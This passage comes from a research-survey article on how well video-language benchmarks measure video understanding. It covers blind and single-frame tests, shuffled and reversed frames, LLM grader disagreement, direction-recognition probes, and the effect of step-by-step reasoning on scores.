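| Trained on the full set | 53.3% | 42.9% |
| Trained on the filtered set | 59.5% | 47.9% |

The model trained on the filtered set scored 6.2 points higher than the one trained on the full set, despite using less data. However, most of that difference arose because training on the full set made the model worse, and the filtered set improved on the untrained model by only 2.3 points. Two thirds of the 6.2 points come from MMVU, one of the knowledge-heavy benchmarks. Better use of the video is therefore only one possible explanation, although the results on questions that GPT-5-mini couldn't answer without the video support it.

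The comparison has other weaknesses. The model trained on the full set was Video-R1, an existing system that also had a supervised warm-up stage, so the choice of questions may not be the only difference. Removing the questions GPT-5-mini could answer also removes many easy ones. Training a model on a random 69.1% of the data, or on equally hard questions with text clues left in, would have made the cause clearer.

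### Training a model on the test set

An ordinary blind test shows only what a model can already do without the video. On action count, GPT-4o happened to favour the number 3. A model that favoured 2 would have scored lower, which would have made the task look sounder than it is. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that designers run a tougher check before releasing a benchmark.

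Researchers split the test questions at random into five parts. They train a text-only language model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and correct answers in four of the parts, then test it on the fifth. They repeat this for each part, a method called cross-validation, so that every question is scored using a model that never trained on it. If the score rises well above the same model's score before training, the questions contain patterns that a model can learn without seeing the video.

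Brown and colleagues didn't apply the check to MVBench, but the benchmark's action count task shows how it would work. In each round, the model would train on 160 questions, about 72 of which have the answer "3". It would soon learn to answer "3", whichever number it gave most often before training.

The effect of training varied greatly between benchmarks. VSI-Bench has questions about sizes, distances and positions in videos of indoor scenes, while MMMU and MMStar use still images. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the average probability the model gives to the right option. For VSI-Bench's numerical questions, the score depends on how close the answer is to the correct value.

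| Benchmark | Blind score before training | Blind score after training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU (multiple choice) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |

VSI-Bench generates most of its questions from templates, and more than half of its counting answers are "2", but an untrained model hasn't learned this pattern. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, about the same as on MMStar, so the two benchmarks would have looked about equally sound in an ordinary blind test. Training raised its score by 13.6 points on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and by only 5.4 on MMStar.

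On MMMU, by contrast, blind answers come mostly from knowledge the model already has. GPT-4o can answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image, but training Qwen2-7B on the test set barely improved its score. The small gain on VideoMME suggests that the high blind scores in Zhang and colleagues' tests also come more from knowledge and elimination than from patterns in the answer key, although a stronger model might find patterns that Qwen2-7B missed.

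Developers aren't supposed to train on test answers, but they often train on questions from the same source. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 new questions made with VSI-Bench's templates from other scenes. Its score with video rose by 20.4 points, from 36.7% to 57.1%, and its score without video rose by 18.8 points, from 25.9% to 44.7%. Judged only by its score with video, the model would have seemed much better at understanding space than before. Training on questions from the same source may also explain VideoChat2's high score on MVBench's counterfactual questions.

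Designers can repair a benchmark by removing the questions that a blind model predicts most reliably. Brown and colleagues remove them in batches and rescore the rest after each batch, because removing some questions changes which of the others are predictable. They stop when they reach a set limit or when no remaining question scores too high.

Their largest pruning of VSI-Bench removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, using hand-written rules instead of this automatic loop. The blind score of the trained LLaVA-Video-7B fell from 44.7% to 32.0%, while its score with video fell from 57.1% to 48.7%, so the gap widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 points on average, so the widening came from which questions were removed. Removing that many with the automatic method widened the gap to between 14.1 and 14.7 points.

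Pruning also changes what a benchmark covers. The hand-written rules removed 85.7% of VSI-Bench's medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones, so Brown and colleagues released the pruned version as a separate benchmark. A wider gap between scores with and without the video shows that the remaining questions depend more on seeing it, but not that they require more reasoning steps.

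### Taking the options away

Because the answer options give away so much, *VideoEval-Pro* (Ma, Ren and colleagues, 2025) removed them. It started with 5,562 multiple-choice questions from four long-video benchmarks and kept only those about videos longer than ten minutes, with short answers that made sense without the options. It also excluded any question that Gemini 2.0 Flash could answer from one random frame both with and without the options. GPT-4o judged answers to the remaining 1,289 questions.

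All 21 models scored lower without the answer options, by 15.8 to 26.0 points. GPT-4.1 scored 64.0% on the multiple-choice version and 40.8% on the open-ended one. The results page for TIGER-Lab's *VideoEval-Pro* includes later models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 69.1% with the options and 44.2% without them.

Random guessing accounts for a good part of this. If GPT-4.1 knows the 40.8% of answers it got right in the open version and guesses on the rest, it should score 55.6% with four options (40.8% + 59.2%/4) and 50.7% with six. So guessing explains roughly 10 to 15 of the 23 points. The remaining 8 to 13 points must come from other ways the options helped, or from differences in grading.

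Some of the help that models get from answer options looks illegitimate. Asked what is at a war memorial in Toronto, Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly chose "Thousands of Canadian flags" from the options. Without them, it replied that the video showed scenes from a film and not the memorial. It had apparently not found the relevant part of the video, and may have chosen the flags only because Toronto is in Canada. In another case, it chose "Ox cart" with options but called the animal a horse without them. That is harder to judge, because a person who has seen an unfamiliar animal may also recognise the right name in a list.

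The open answers also separated perception from reasoning more clearly. Ma and colleagues distinguish local perception, such as recognising an object in a short part of the video, from local reasoning, such as working out the causes or order of events in that part. With multiple-choice options, GPT-4.1 scored 68.8% on perception and 68.7% on reasoning. Without them, it scored 47.2% and 29.9%, a gap of 17 points. There are only about 147 local reasoning questions, and some need only the order of two events, so this isn't a clean measure of multi-step reasoning. A grader is also more likely to reject a correct answer about a cause, because it can be worded in more ways than the name of an object. Still, equal multiple-choice scores are poor evidence that a model reasons as well as it perceives.

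### When graders disagree

Open-ended questions keep models from guessing among listed options, but the answers are harder to grade. Ma and colleagues instruct the grader to give no credit to an answer that omits an essential detail or hedges with "possibly" or "I think". They acknowledge that an automatic grader may have its own biases, and that their scores will become impossible to reproduce if OpenAI withdraws the version of GPT-4o they used.

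Cores and colleagues' two graders, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B, differed by more than 20 points on the same MSRVTT-QA answers, as they had on MSVD-QA. Llama's text-only answers scored 23.9% when GPT-3.5 graded them and 47.8% when Llama did.

Llama gave much higher scores than GPT-3.5 to answers from models that hadn't seen the video, and slightly lower scores to those from a model that had, so researchers couldn't correct for the disagreement by subtracting a constant. On MSRVTT-QA, the difference between Tarsier-34B with video and GPT-4o without it was 43.1 points when GPT-3.5 graded the answers and only 20.6 when Llama did. Estimates of how much the questions depend on the video therefore vary with the grader.

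Some individual grades were plainly wrong. GPT-3.5 gave the highest mark to a blind model that answered a question about a video with a general list of desert plants, which had nothing to do with the correct answer. Dropping the options also still leaves clues in the question itself. A blind model can guess that a person wears a watch on the left hand, or that someone in black clothes has black trousers. Even with GPT-3.5 as the grader, GPT-4o answered 29.0% of MSVD-QA questions correctly with neither video nor options.

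Scores from newer graders still differ, though by less. When Piercy and colleagues graded the same answers with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, the scores differed by up to 11.9 points. Repeated scoring of the same answers varied far less, with a standard deviation of at most 0.65 points over three runs. On the Perception Test questions, the two graders' scores for Gemini 3.6 Flash were close, at 65.6% and 64.5%. The cut-off for a correct answer mattered more than the choice of grader. The average gap between multiple-choice and open scores ranged from 13.0 to 42.2 points, depending on the cut-off.

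Letting the grader see some of the evidence might improve grading. In *CG-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of long videos, GPT-4o first decides whether it can judge an answer from the text alone. If it can't, it also receives visual material from the video. This should help when several different descriptions of a scene are correct, but the grader can then make perceptual mistakes too.

Piercy and colleagues tried a compromise for AI agents that search a video over many steps. The agent investigates without seeing the options, which appear only when it has to give its final answer. This avoids grading free text and keeps the options from guiding the search. Across three agents and six benchmarks, scores stayed within 3.4 points of those from ordinary multiple choice. These agents therefore got most of the benefit of having options when they chose an answer, not while they looked for evidence. The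 agent still sees any clues in the options when it makes its final choice, so an uneven answer key like the one in action count would remain a problem.

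## Tests that show one frame or scramble the order

Single-frame and shuffle tests remove information about how events unfold over time but, unlike blind tests, still give the model visual input. If the model scores about as well as it does with the original video, it didn't need that information to answer the questions.

Action recognition researchers encountered this problem early. In some older datasets, a model could label a clip "diving" from a single frame that showed a swimming pool. In 2022, two teams found a similar problem in tasks that combine video with language.

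### One well-chosen frame

Buch, Eyzaguirre and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the "Video" in Video-Language Understanding*, built an "atemporal probe", a small model that has to answer from a single frame but may choose which one. It works in three steps:

1. CLIP, an existing model that matches images with text, turns each sampled frame into a list of numbers.
2. A small network compares these lists, without knowing their order, and picks one.
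3. The probe selects the answer whose text best matches that frame.

The researchers trained only the network in the second step. They tested the probe on three benchmarks. In MSR-VTT-MC, the model picks the caption that fits a clip. How2QA uses instructional videos, and NExT-QA focuses on causes and the order of events.

| Benchmark | Chance | CLIP, random frame | Probe, chosen frame | Best earlier video model |
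|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSR-VTT-MC | 20.0% | 84.8% | 93.2% | 92.1% |
| How2QA | 25.0% | 50.1% | 65.1% | 60.9% |
| NExT-QA | 20.0% | 43.7% | 49.2% | 50.4% |

On NExT-QA, the probe did better than the video model on questions about causes (48.3% against 46.8%) and worse on questions about time (46.7% against 52.1%). Some "how" questions needed very little information, and one could be answered from a clear frame of a child on a cycle. Some counting questions in How2QA needed only a frame that showed all the items.

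But a video model that gets half the questions wrong is easy to match. After correcting for guessing, the probe's 49.2% accuracy on NExT-QA implies that it could answer about 37% of the questions. The rest may need several frames, or they may just be too hard for CLIP.

Buch and colleagues used the confidence of several single-frame probes to pick out questions that seemed to need more than one frame. The probe scored 20.2% on this subset, as expected from how they chose the questions. But a video model called HGA scored 44.1%, so many of the questions could be answered from the video. On the full benchmark, the two scores were only half a point apart.

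A random frame is a much weaker test than a chosen one. Suppose the brand name on a packet is readable in 3 of a clip's 24 frames, and the question has five options. A model that reads the name when it can and guesses otherwise would score

3/24 + (21/24 × 1/5) = 30%

from a random frame, but 100% if it could choose the frame. A random frame therefore tests whether a typical moment gives the answer away, while a chosen frame tests whether any moment does. This matters when designers use random frames to filter out easy questions. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *TIME*, dropped a question if at least two of three models answered it correctly from one random frame. The packet question would survive that filter almost four times out of five, although it takes a single glance.

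Choosing a frame can also make a single frame seem more informative than it is. Buch and colleagues first tried an idealised version that picks whichever frame leads to the right answer. If each of 16 frames led to an independent random guess among five options, at least one guess would be right 97% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁶). The trained probe avoids this problem because it chooses a frame without access to the correct answer during the test.

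### Training on single frames

In *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning*, Lei, Berg and Bansal (2022) trained their model, Singularity, on one random frame of a video at each step, so it could not learn from the order of events. When they tested it on questions, they gave it 12 frames per video.

Lei and colleagues trained a model on single frames, and it roughly matched models trained on many frames. It scored 92.1% on MSR-VTT-MC, level with the best of them. It scored 43.1% on ActivityNet-QA, against 41.4% for the best of the others, but was slightly behind on MSRVTT-QA, at 43.5% against 44.3%. The researchers concluded that these datasets have a "static appearance bias", meaning that models can score well on them by recognising objects and scenes.

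This result shows that a model could reach a competitive score without training on the order of frames. It doesn't show that one frame is enough to answer the questions, though people sometimes cite it that way. Singularity used 12 frames during the test, which made it more likely to include the right moment, and it needed a lot of pre-training on images and clips to close the gap with a similar multi-frame model. To test movement more directly, the team built a search task in which the query describes an action without naming the object, such as "Throwing [something] in the air and catching it".

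### One frame, shuffled frames and reversed frames on MVBench

Cores and colleagues applied these tests to newer models in 2024. Their scores for all 20 MVBench tasks, where chance is 27.3%, include the following (a dash means they gave no overall score):

| Model | One random frame | Shuffled | Reversed | Normal order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.8% | – | – | 49.1% |
| VideoChat2 | – | 49.8% | 46.7% | 51.0% |
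| PLLaVA-34B | – | 56.7% | 56.2% | 58.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48.5% | 56.8% | 53.1% | 60.5% |
| Tarsier-34B | 45.1% | 61.2% | 67.7% | 67.6% |

On MVBench, GPT-4o scored only 1.3 points higher when it saw the rest of the video than when it saw one frame. Other models gained much more, so GPT-4o seems to have made poor use of the extra frames, and its small gain is not strong evidence against the benchmark.

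Results for individual tasks are easier to interpret. In scene transition, GPT-4o scored 84.0% from one random frame and 83.5% from the video. This is consistent with the task's sample question, which can be answered by recognising either of two places. In fine-grained pose, Tarsier-34B scored 22.5% from one frame, 56.5% from shuffled frames and 64.5% from ordered ones, as we would expect if it had to tell sitting down from standing up. But GPT-4o scored slightly higher on the same task with shuffled frames (69.0%) than with ordered ones (65.5%), so the effect of frame order depends on the model as well as the question.

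### Splitting one score into stages

Tarsier-34B was tested on every version of both MVBench and NExT-QA, so its scores can be broken down by input. On MVBench, it scored 67.6% with the ordered video, 40.3 points above chance.

| What the model received | MVBench score | Points added | Share | NExT-QA score | Points added | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (chance) | 27.3% | | | 20.0% | | |
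| Question and options | 35.7% | 8.4 | 21% | 47.6% | 27.6 | 47% |
| One random frame as well | 45.1% | 9.4 | 23% | 71.3% | 23.7 | 40% |
| All the frames, shuffled | 61.2% | 16.1 | 40% | 78.5% | 7.2 | 12% |
| All the frames, in order | 67.6% | 6.4 | 16% | 79.0% | 0.5 | 1% |

By this measure, frame order accounts for about a sixth of Tarsier-34B's performance on MVBench and almost none of its performance on NExT-QA, a benchmark meant to test causal and temporal reasoning.

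The split is only a guide, partly because each stage is a difference between averages. MVBench has 4,000 questions, so a gain of 6.4 points is a net gain of 256 correct answers. The model could have gained 256 and lost none, or gained 656 and lost 400. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) defines order sensitivity question by question:

order sensitivity = (1/n) × Σ (correct with ordered frames − correct with shuffled frames)

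where n is the number of questions and "correct" is 1 or 0. The average comes out the same as the difference between the two scores, but the paired version lets researchers count gains and losses separately and estimate the uncertainty properly.

The results at each stage also depend on how familiar the model is with that kind of input. Tarsier-34B had trained on five times as much video as image data, which Cores and colleagues suggest may explain its weak single-frame scores. If so, some of the improvement shown in the table's later stages comes from information already present in a single frame. Shuffled frames are also unusual input and may confuse a model even when the question doesn't depend on their order.

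### Why reversed video can score as well as normal video

Reversing the frames did not lower Tarsier-34B's MVBench score, even though some of the benchmark's questions have a different right answer when the clip runs backwards. With normal video, the model scored 97.0% on the action antonym task, where it has to tell an action from its opposite. If it had been following the direction of each action, reversal would have made "put on" look like "take off", and errors on this task alone could have lowered its overall score by nearly 5 points.

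The wording of the options probably helped, since some of the opposites make no sense. Gains on other tasks may also have hidden losses on this one. A third possibility is that Tarsier-34B answered as if events happened in their usual direction. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (Rahman, 2026) reports this tendency in newer models. It tested seven of them on reversed clips, and for six, 59–75% of the wrong answers would have been right for the forward clip, against about 37% if the errors had been random. If Tarsier-34B had the same tendency, it would often give the original answer to a reversed clip, which would be correct according to the answer key.

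Reversing the videos in MVBench lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score by 7.4 points, twice as much as shuffling the frames did. Gemini's answers apparently depended on the direction of some events, so reversal made some of them wrong. Cores and colleagues say that performance on MVBench is the same with reversed and normal video, which is true of Tarsier-34B but not of Gemini.

### What a shuffle test can and can't show

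If a model scores about as well when the frames are shuffled, that suggests it could do without their order, but the questions may still require reasoning. For example, Perception Test's bookmark question might require a solver to combine a frame of the bookmark going into a red book with one of the red book going into a backpack, but the solver could see those frames in either order.

Some perception questions also need several frames but don't depend much on their order. Rahman found this with questions about speed in TempCompass, a benchmark of short clips. Two families of models, Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL, gained 11 points on these questions when they saw the full video instead of one frame. Putting shuffled frames back in order added only 5 points for Molmo2 and 1 for Qwen3-VL. This is presumably because an object that appears in widely separated places has moved fast, whichever frame comes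 first.

The largest stage in the MVBench split is the 16.1 points gained by adding more frames in random order. That gain could therefore include some reasoning across moments, or it could come entirely from finding the right moment. If the three frames with a readable packet are consecutive, a model that receives every third frame will always get one of them. Its score on that question would rise from 30% to 100% without the model combining information across frames.

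Some evidence suggests that finding the relevant moment matters a lot. *Moment-Video* (2026) tested three models on questions about brief events. Shuffling the frames lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 7.9 points, while removing the frames that showed the key event lowered it by 7.7 to 15.0. (The removal test used 300 of the 1,000 questions, so the two ranges aren't strictly comparable.) Counting was an exception to the idea that visibility matters most. Shuffling lowered Qwen3.6-27B's counting accuracy from 21.4% to 11.0%. All the frames were still there, but it is hard to tell one event from two without knowing which frames belong together.

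On MVBench, Song and colleagues measured 55% accuracy with 8 frames, 69% with 32 and 64% with 128. When they took all 32 frames from a random tenth of the clip, accuracy fell to 56% of its usual level, while shuffling the frames reduced it only to 75%.

Even so, if a score of 69% falls to 75% of its original value, the loss is about 17 points, far more than the 6.4 points that Tarsier-34B lost. That is about 40% of the margin over chance, compared with 16% for Tarsier-34B. The sample was only 300 questions, but the difference is large enough to suggest that MVBench depends on frame order more than the 2024 results implied. Older models may not have been able to use frame order.

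Ratios like these also understate the effect of shuffling, because a model that guesses at random keeps 100% of its accuracy. *What Happens When* (2025) similarly reports that LLaVA-OneVision kept over 82% of its accuracy across nine benchmarks when the frames were shuffled. On a four-option test, a fall from 50% to 41% would preserve 82% of the accuracy but remove 36% of the margin over the 25% expected by chance.

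### When a model ignores useful order

When shuffling the frames doesn't lower a model's score, the test can't show whether the questions don't need the order or the model doesn't use it. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) reports an example from DFEW, a collection of facial-expression clips. Qwen3-VL's score rose slightly when the frames were shuffled, from 0.551 to 0.554, while specialist vision models did much worse on shuffled frames. The specialists may have scored lower partly because shuffled frames were unfamiliar, but their results suggest that the order contained useful information and Qwen3-VL didn't use it.

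Comparing the same model before and after further training gives cleaner evidence, because the questions stay the same. *ORDO* (2026) describes a method that trains models on examples whose answers depend on frame order. On TOMATO, a benchmark of movement and change, shuffling or reversing the frames lowered the original models' scores by about 9 points. After training, the drop was between 24 and 30 points. Testing only the original models would have made TOMATO seem much less dependent on frame order than it is.

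The opposite mistake is to assume that a question needs frame order when the particular clip can make order unnecessary. *Before It Fades* (2026) includes a question about the final state of a game with a hidden object, which a model could answer from the last frame alone. Reversing the frames barely changed the model's response. Object shuffle questions are among MVBench's better candidates for multi-step reasoning, but a clip whose last frame shows the answer would remove the need for that reasoning.

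Models can also get the order from the position number they receive with each frame. Rahman reversed the frames but left each one with its original number. Qwen3-VL then described the reversed events, while Molmo2 described the original ones, even though it handled reversed clips correctly when the numbers matched. Both had gained about 20 points from the full video over a single frame, so an ordinary frame test would not have distinguished them. If a researcher shuffles the frames but leaves the original numbers attached, a model like Molmo2 might recover the order from the numbers and seem not to need it.

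### Can models tell which way an object moved?

Lee and colleagues tested whether models can recognise direction of movement, using synthetic clips in which one object moves left, right, up or down. The object is either a plain shape or a cut-out photograph, and the background is either artificial or a photographed scene. Each of the four combinations has 6,000 clips, 1,500 for each direction. The researchers varied where the object starts and ends, so that models couldn't infer the direction from its position in one frame, and randomised the order of the four answer options.

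They also used real videos, including 899 clips of people walking, jogging or running to the left or right.

| Model | Synthetic clips (chance 25%) | People moving (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 25.9% | 50.3% |
| LLaVA-Video-72B | 30.6% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4o | 43.3% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 49.7% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.5% | 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57.3% | 62.0% |

LLaVA-Video-7B did no better than guessing, yet it scored 59.5% on MVBench, 64.6% on Perception Test and 82.7% on NExT-QA. Wang and colleagues had found a similar contrast in InternVL 2.5, which scored 72.1% on MVBench but 29.3% on their questions about direction, where chance is 25%. A model can therefore get a respectable general score while being almost unable to tell directions apart.

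To find the cause, Lee and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the direction from LLaVA-Video-7B's internal numbers at several stages of processing. On the clips with plain shapes and artificial backgrounds, the probe was right 99.8% of the time at the output of the visual encoder and about 95% of the time at the last position before the answer. The model itself answered correctly only 27.6% of the time.

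This difference is called a "direction binding gap", meaning that the information is present but the model fails to connect it to the right answer. All nine models tested had a gap of at least 31 points. The multiple-choice format didn't cause the problem, since LLaVA-Video-7B scored 19.7% when it answered in its own words. Prompting didn't help much either. Labelling the edges of the picture and telling the model to work through the object's positions step by step raised its score only to 34.7%.

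A likely reason is that models are trained on few questions that depend on direction. In four large training sets for video-language models, such questions made up at most 0.8–1.9% of the total. The true share is probably much lower, because the automatic classifier also flagged many questions that didn't depend on direction.

The probe results show that a trained classifier can extract the direction, but they don't establish that the model perceives it and merely can't express it. When a probe trained on the plain shapes was applied to photographed objects in photographed scenes, its accuracy at the point where visual information enters the language model was 28.5%, close to chance. The signal seems to take different forms in different kinds of clip, so the language model may never have received one it could use consistently.

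*ORDO* reports mixed evidence on whether newer models share the problem. In Qwen3.5-9B, a probe could identify the movement with up to 84% accuracy while the model's choice between two answers was at chance, much as in LLaVA-Video-7B. In Molmo2-8B, however, linear probes never exceeded 66%, so a failure to connect perception with the answer can't be the whole explanation for that model. The strongest current models are well ahead of any Lee and colleagues tested, and Gemini 4 Carbon scores 87% on Cores and colleagues' TVBench, which includes questions about direction.

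Training can largely fix the weakness. Lee and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 100,000 synthetic examples and also trained it to predict the object's movement from the difference between neighbouring frames. Its accuracy on the synthetic test clips rose from 25.9% to 85.9%, and its average on real videos rose from 43.1% to 64.5%. But its MVBench score rose by only 1.3 points, to 60.8%, and its NExT-QA score fell by 1.4 points. Moving direction is one of MVBench's 20 tasks, so even a model that went from guessing to a perfect score on that task would gain only 3.75 points overall.

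## Whether step-by-step thinking raises scores

Researchers can test whether a benchmark requires multi-step reasoning, without changing the video, by comparing a model's direct answers with its step-by-step answers, in which it writes out its reasoning first. For the tea question, a model could write down where the salt went, where that jar moved and which jar the spoon went into. Each step depends on the one before, so writing them down should help. The apron question requires only a colour, so there are no intermediate steps to write down. Step-by-step answers should therefore score higher than direct ones on a benchmark with many questions like the tea question, but about the same on one made up mostly of questions like the apron question.

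The weak point of this argument is that step-by-step thinking can fail to raise a score either because the questions didn't need it or because the model reasoned badly. A higher score is also ambiguous, since describing each frame might just help the model perceive the video more accurately.

How researchers get a model to reason also matters. They can prompt an ordinary model to reason step by step, which it may never have learned to do well, or use a model trained to reason at length (a "thinking" version or mode).

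### Prompting models to think aloud

*When Thinking Drifts* (Luo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) compares direct and step-by-step answers on ten benchmarks. The main comparison covers three open models: two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, and Video-R1-7B, which its developers had already trained to reason in writing. The paper also covers GPT-4o, a stronger model. The step-by-step prompt asked the model to ponder like a human, using phrases such as "let me think" and "wait", and encouraged it to check its own reasoning.

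Here is how many points each model gained or lost by answering step by step:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVBench | +2.2 | −3.8 | −5.4 |
| Video-MME | −1.7 | −4.5 | −2.7 |
| TempCompass | +1.5 | −2.4 | −7.5 |
| TVBench | +5.8 | −2.3 | +2.0 |
| Vinoground (strictest score) | −0.2 | −2.0 | −0.2 |
| VideoMMMU | +8.3 | +0.5 | −7.9 |
| MMVU | +3.4 | −3.7 | −5.9 |
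| VSI-Bench | +17.5 | −0.9 | −4.7 |
| VideoHallucer | +1.6 | −7.7 | −4.4 |
| EventHallusion | −0.3 | +2.8 | −5.0 |

Video-R1 lost accuracy on several benchmarks as well, despite its training.

GPT-4o's results fit the argument that general video benchmarks mainly measure perception. The model gained most from step-by-step thinking on VSI-Bench, where it has to estimate sizes and distances, and on VideoMMMU, which tests college-level subjects. It gained little on MVBench and lost a little on Video-MME. The small gain on MVBench is about what we would expect from its mix of questions. The five tasks that plausibly require inference make up a quarter of the score, so even a gain of 8 points on each would raise the total by only 2.

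The two Qwen columns don't follow this pattern. VideoMMMU presumably requires as much reasoning from a small model as from GPT-4o, yet it was the 3B model's worst result. So the small models' losses can't be used to measure how much reasoning the questions require.

Results for separate MVBench tasks are more useful, because they compare easy and hard questions within one model. Luo and colleagues report that step-by-step answering lowered accuracy on tasks that take a quick judgement, such as scene transition, and raised it on counting actions and counting moving objects. That agrees with a reading of the questions. The sample scene transition question needs one observation, while a count needs a running total that a model can keep in writing. (The gain on action count deserves some suspicion, since the answer key is so uneven that a model can gain just by saying "3" more often.)

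One kind of question in their examples goes against the pattern. Action prediction is one of the few MVBench tasks that require inference. Yet when asked what a person will do next, a model sometimes reasoned from early events and ignored later ones, although it answered correctly without writing out its reasoning.

### Forced reasoning on Video-MME

A model might also write reasoning that has nothing to do with the video. Fan, Li and Zhuang (2026), in *Chains That See, Answers That Don't*, checked for this on Video-MME with two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. They gave the 7B model 396 questions and the 32B model 300, spread evenly over the benchmark's 12 task types, with 16 frames per video. Each model answered every question under four conditions:

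- It gave only the letter.
- It wrote at least five numbered steps, each citing a frame, and then the letter.
- It wrote the letter first and justified it afterwards in five steps.
- It gave only the letter, without seeing the video.

Long replies don't always end in a clear answer, so the researchers scored them in two ways. Under strict scoring, they accepted only a clearly stated letter. Under permissive scoring, they also accepted the last A, B, C or D that appeared anywhere in the reply.

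| Model | Direct | Step-by-step, permissive | Step-by-step, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.1% | 53.3% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 61.7% | 59.3% | 56.3% |

Step-by-step reasoning did not help either model, and it probably hurt the 7B model. Only the 7B model's drop under strict scoring stayed statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they chose strict scoring as their main measure after seeing the data. The 32B result is less clear. On the 262 questions where that model stated a clear letter under all four conditions, its step-by-step answers scored 3 points higher than its direct ones. This isn't good evidence of a benefit, because dropping the other 38 questions may have removed some that the model found hard to reason about, but it does show that much of the apparent harm came from unclear replies. The 32B model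 also ran in a compressed 4-bit form, so size was not the only difference between the two models.

To test whether the reasoning depended on the video, the researchers kept each question but swapped in a different video from the same task type. When the 32B model was asked what two people dressed as Spider-Man were doing but was shown a baseball match, it wrote that none of the options applied. Across all the swaps, the old and new reasoning shared only 12–14% of their distinct content words, and the final answer letter changed in 60% of cases for the 7B model and 67% for the 32B model. The models always chose their most likely next word, so these changes were not random variation.

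The researchers also tested step-by-step reasoning with degraded frames. The 32B model scored 58.3% with normal frames, 57.3% with shuffled ones, 45.8% with a single frame repeated and 40.6% with black frames. The 7B model showed the same pattern. So the models' written reasoning depended on what the frames showed, but hardly on their order.

Shuffling also changed 37.5% of the 32B model's answers but lowered its score by only one correct answer out of 96, so most of the changes must have cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another. A model whose answers depend that heavily on irrelevant details of its input is not reasoning reliably, whatever the question requires. However, there was no matching test with direct answers, so the instability may not come from writing out the reasoning steps.

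Asking for a long reply does not by itself explain the lower scores, at least for the larger model. In the answer-first condition, where the letter came before the rest of the reply, the 32B model scored about 2 points above its direct result. The 7B model scored 0.8 points below its direct result under permissive scoring and 3.8 below under strict scoring. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from reasoning before answering.

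Some of the loss from step-by-step thinking also comes from questions that barely require the video. When Fan and colleagues kept only the questions a model got wrong without the video, the 7B model's loss shrank to 2.4 points and the 32B model gained 0.6 points. This comparison slightly favors step-by-step answers, because the test without video used the direct prompt, and removing the questions answered correctly there removes questions that suit that prompt.

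### No need to reason, or bad reasoning?

Luo and colleagues blame what they call "visual thinking drift", in which a model writes down something the video doesn't show, or focuses on one moment, and then reasons sensibly from it. In one of their examples, a hand bends a piece of paper. Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote that the paper looked bent, inferred that the hand was about to straighten it, and chose "straightening", which gets the order of events backwards.

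They offer a simple model of why longer reasoning is riskier. If each step has a probability ε of containing an error, and errors are independent, then

chance that all T steps are right = (1 − ε)^T

If ε is 3%, five steps are all correct 86% of the time, and twenty steps only 54% of the time. The formula is too pessimistic because real models can sometimes recover from a mistake. It also doesn't favour drift over the original argument. A question that requires five inferences carries this risk whether or not the model writes them down, but when a question takes only one look, each written step adds risk without any benefit. Drift would therefore lower scores most on a benchmark of perception questions.

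Some direct evidence suggests that models attend less to the frames as they write. Su and colleagues examined four of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers, three about still images and one from Video-MME. In each answer, at least 90% of the model's attention heads (the components that set how much weight each part of the input gets) gave the visual input less weight in the last quarter of the reply than in the first. Part of this decline is unavoidable, because the weights must add up to one and the written text keeps growing. Their method, which reuses stored visual information between updates, raised the model's Video-MME score from 60.1% to 60.5%. A larger gain might be expected if fading attention were the main reason for losses of 4 or 5 points, but the method was designed mostly for speed and may fix only part of the problem.

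A better way to separate the two explanations is to improve a model's reasoning and check whether its scores change. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning, with an extra reward when a correct answer came with reasoning that a separate language model judged to cite relevant visual details.

| Benchmark | Direct, before training | Step-by-step, before training | Step-by-step, after training |
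|---|---|---|---|
| MVBench | 63.6% | 59.8% | 64.1% |
| Video-MME | 59.2% | 54.7% | 59.3% |
| TVBench | 52.2% | 49.9% | 52.8% |
| VideoMMMU | 47.3% | 47.8% | 52.7% |

On the first three benchmarks, training only brought the model's scores back to almost exactly what they had been when it answered directly. On VideoMMMU, it scored 5.4 points higher than when it answered directly. This is close to what we would expect from the original argument if MVBench and Video-MME mostly require perception and VideoMMMU often requires reasoning as well. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same questions to answer directly, which might also have improved.

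*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (An, Luo and Grauman, 2026) partly separates the effect of written reasoning from the effect of training on similar questions. With 16 frames, Qwen2.5-VL-7B without further training scored 62.6% on MVBench when it answered directly. Four models built on it and trained to reason in writing scored between 62.7% and 63.7%. A version trained on questions from Video-R1's data, but only to give the answer, scored 65.6%. On Video-MME, the same answer-only training raised direct answers from 54.9% to 57.6%, while Video-R1 reached 57.4% with written reasoning. Video-R1's gain on Video-MME may therefore come more from practice on similar questions than from reasoning. However, one of the four reasoning models, Open-o3-Video, outscored the answer-only version on Video-MME, with 59.3%.

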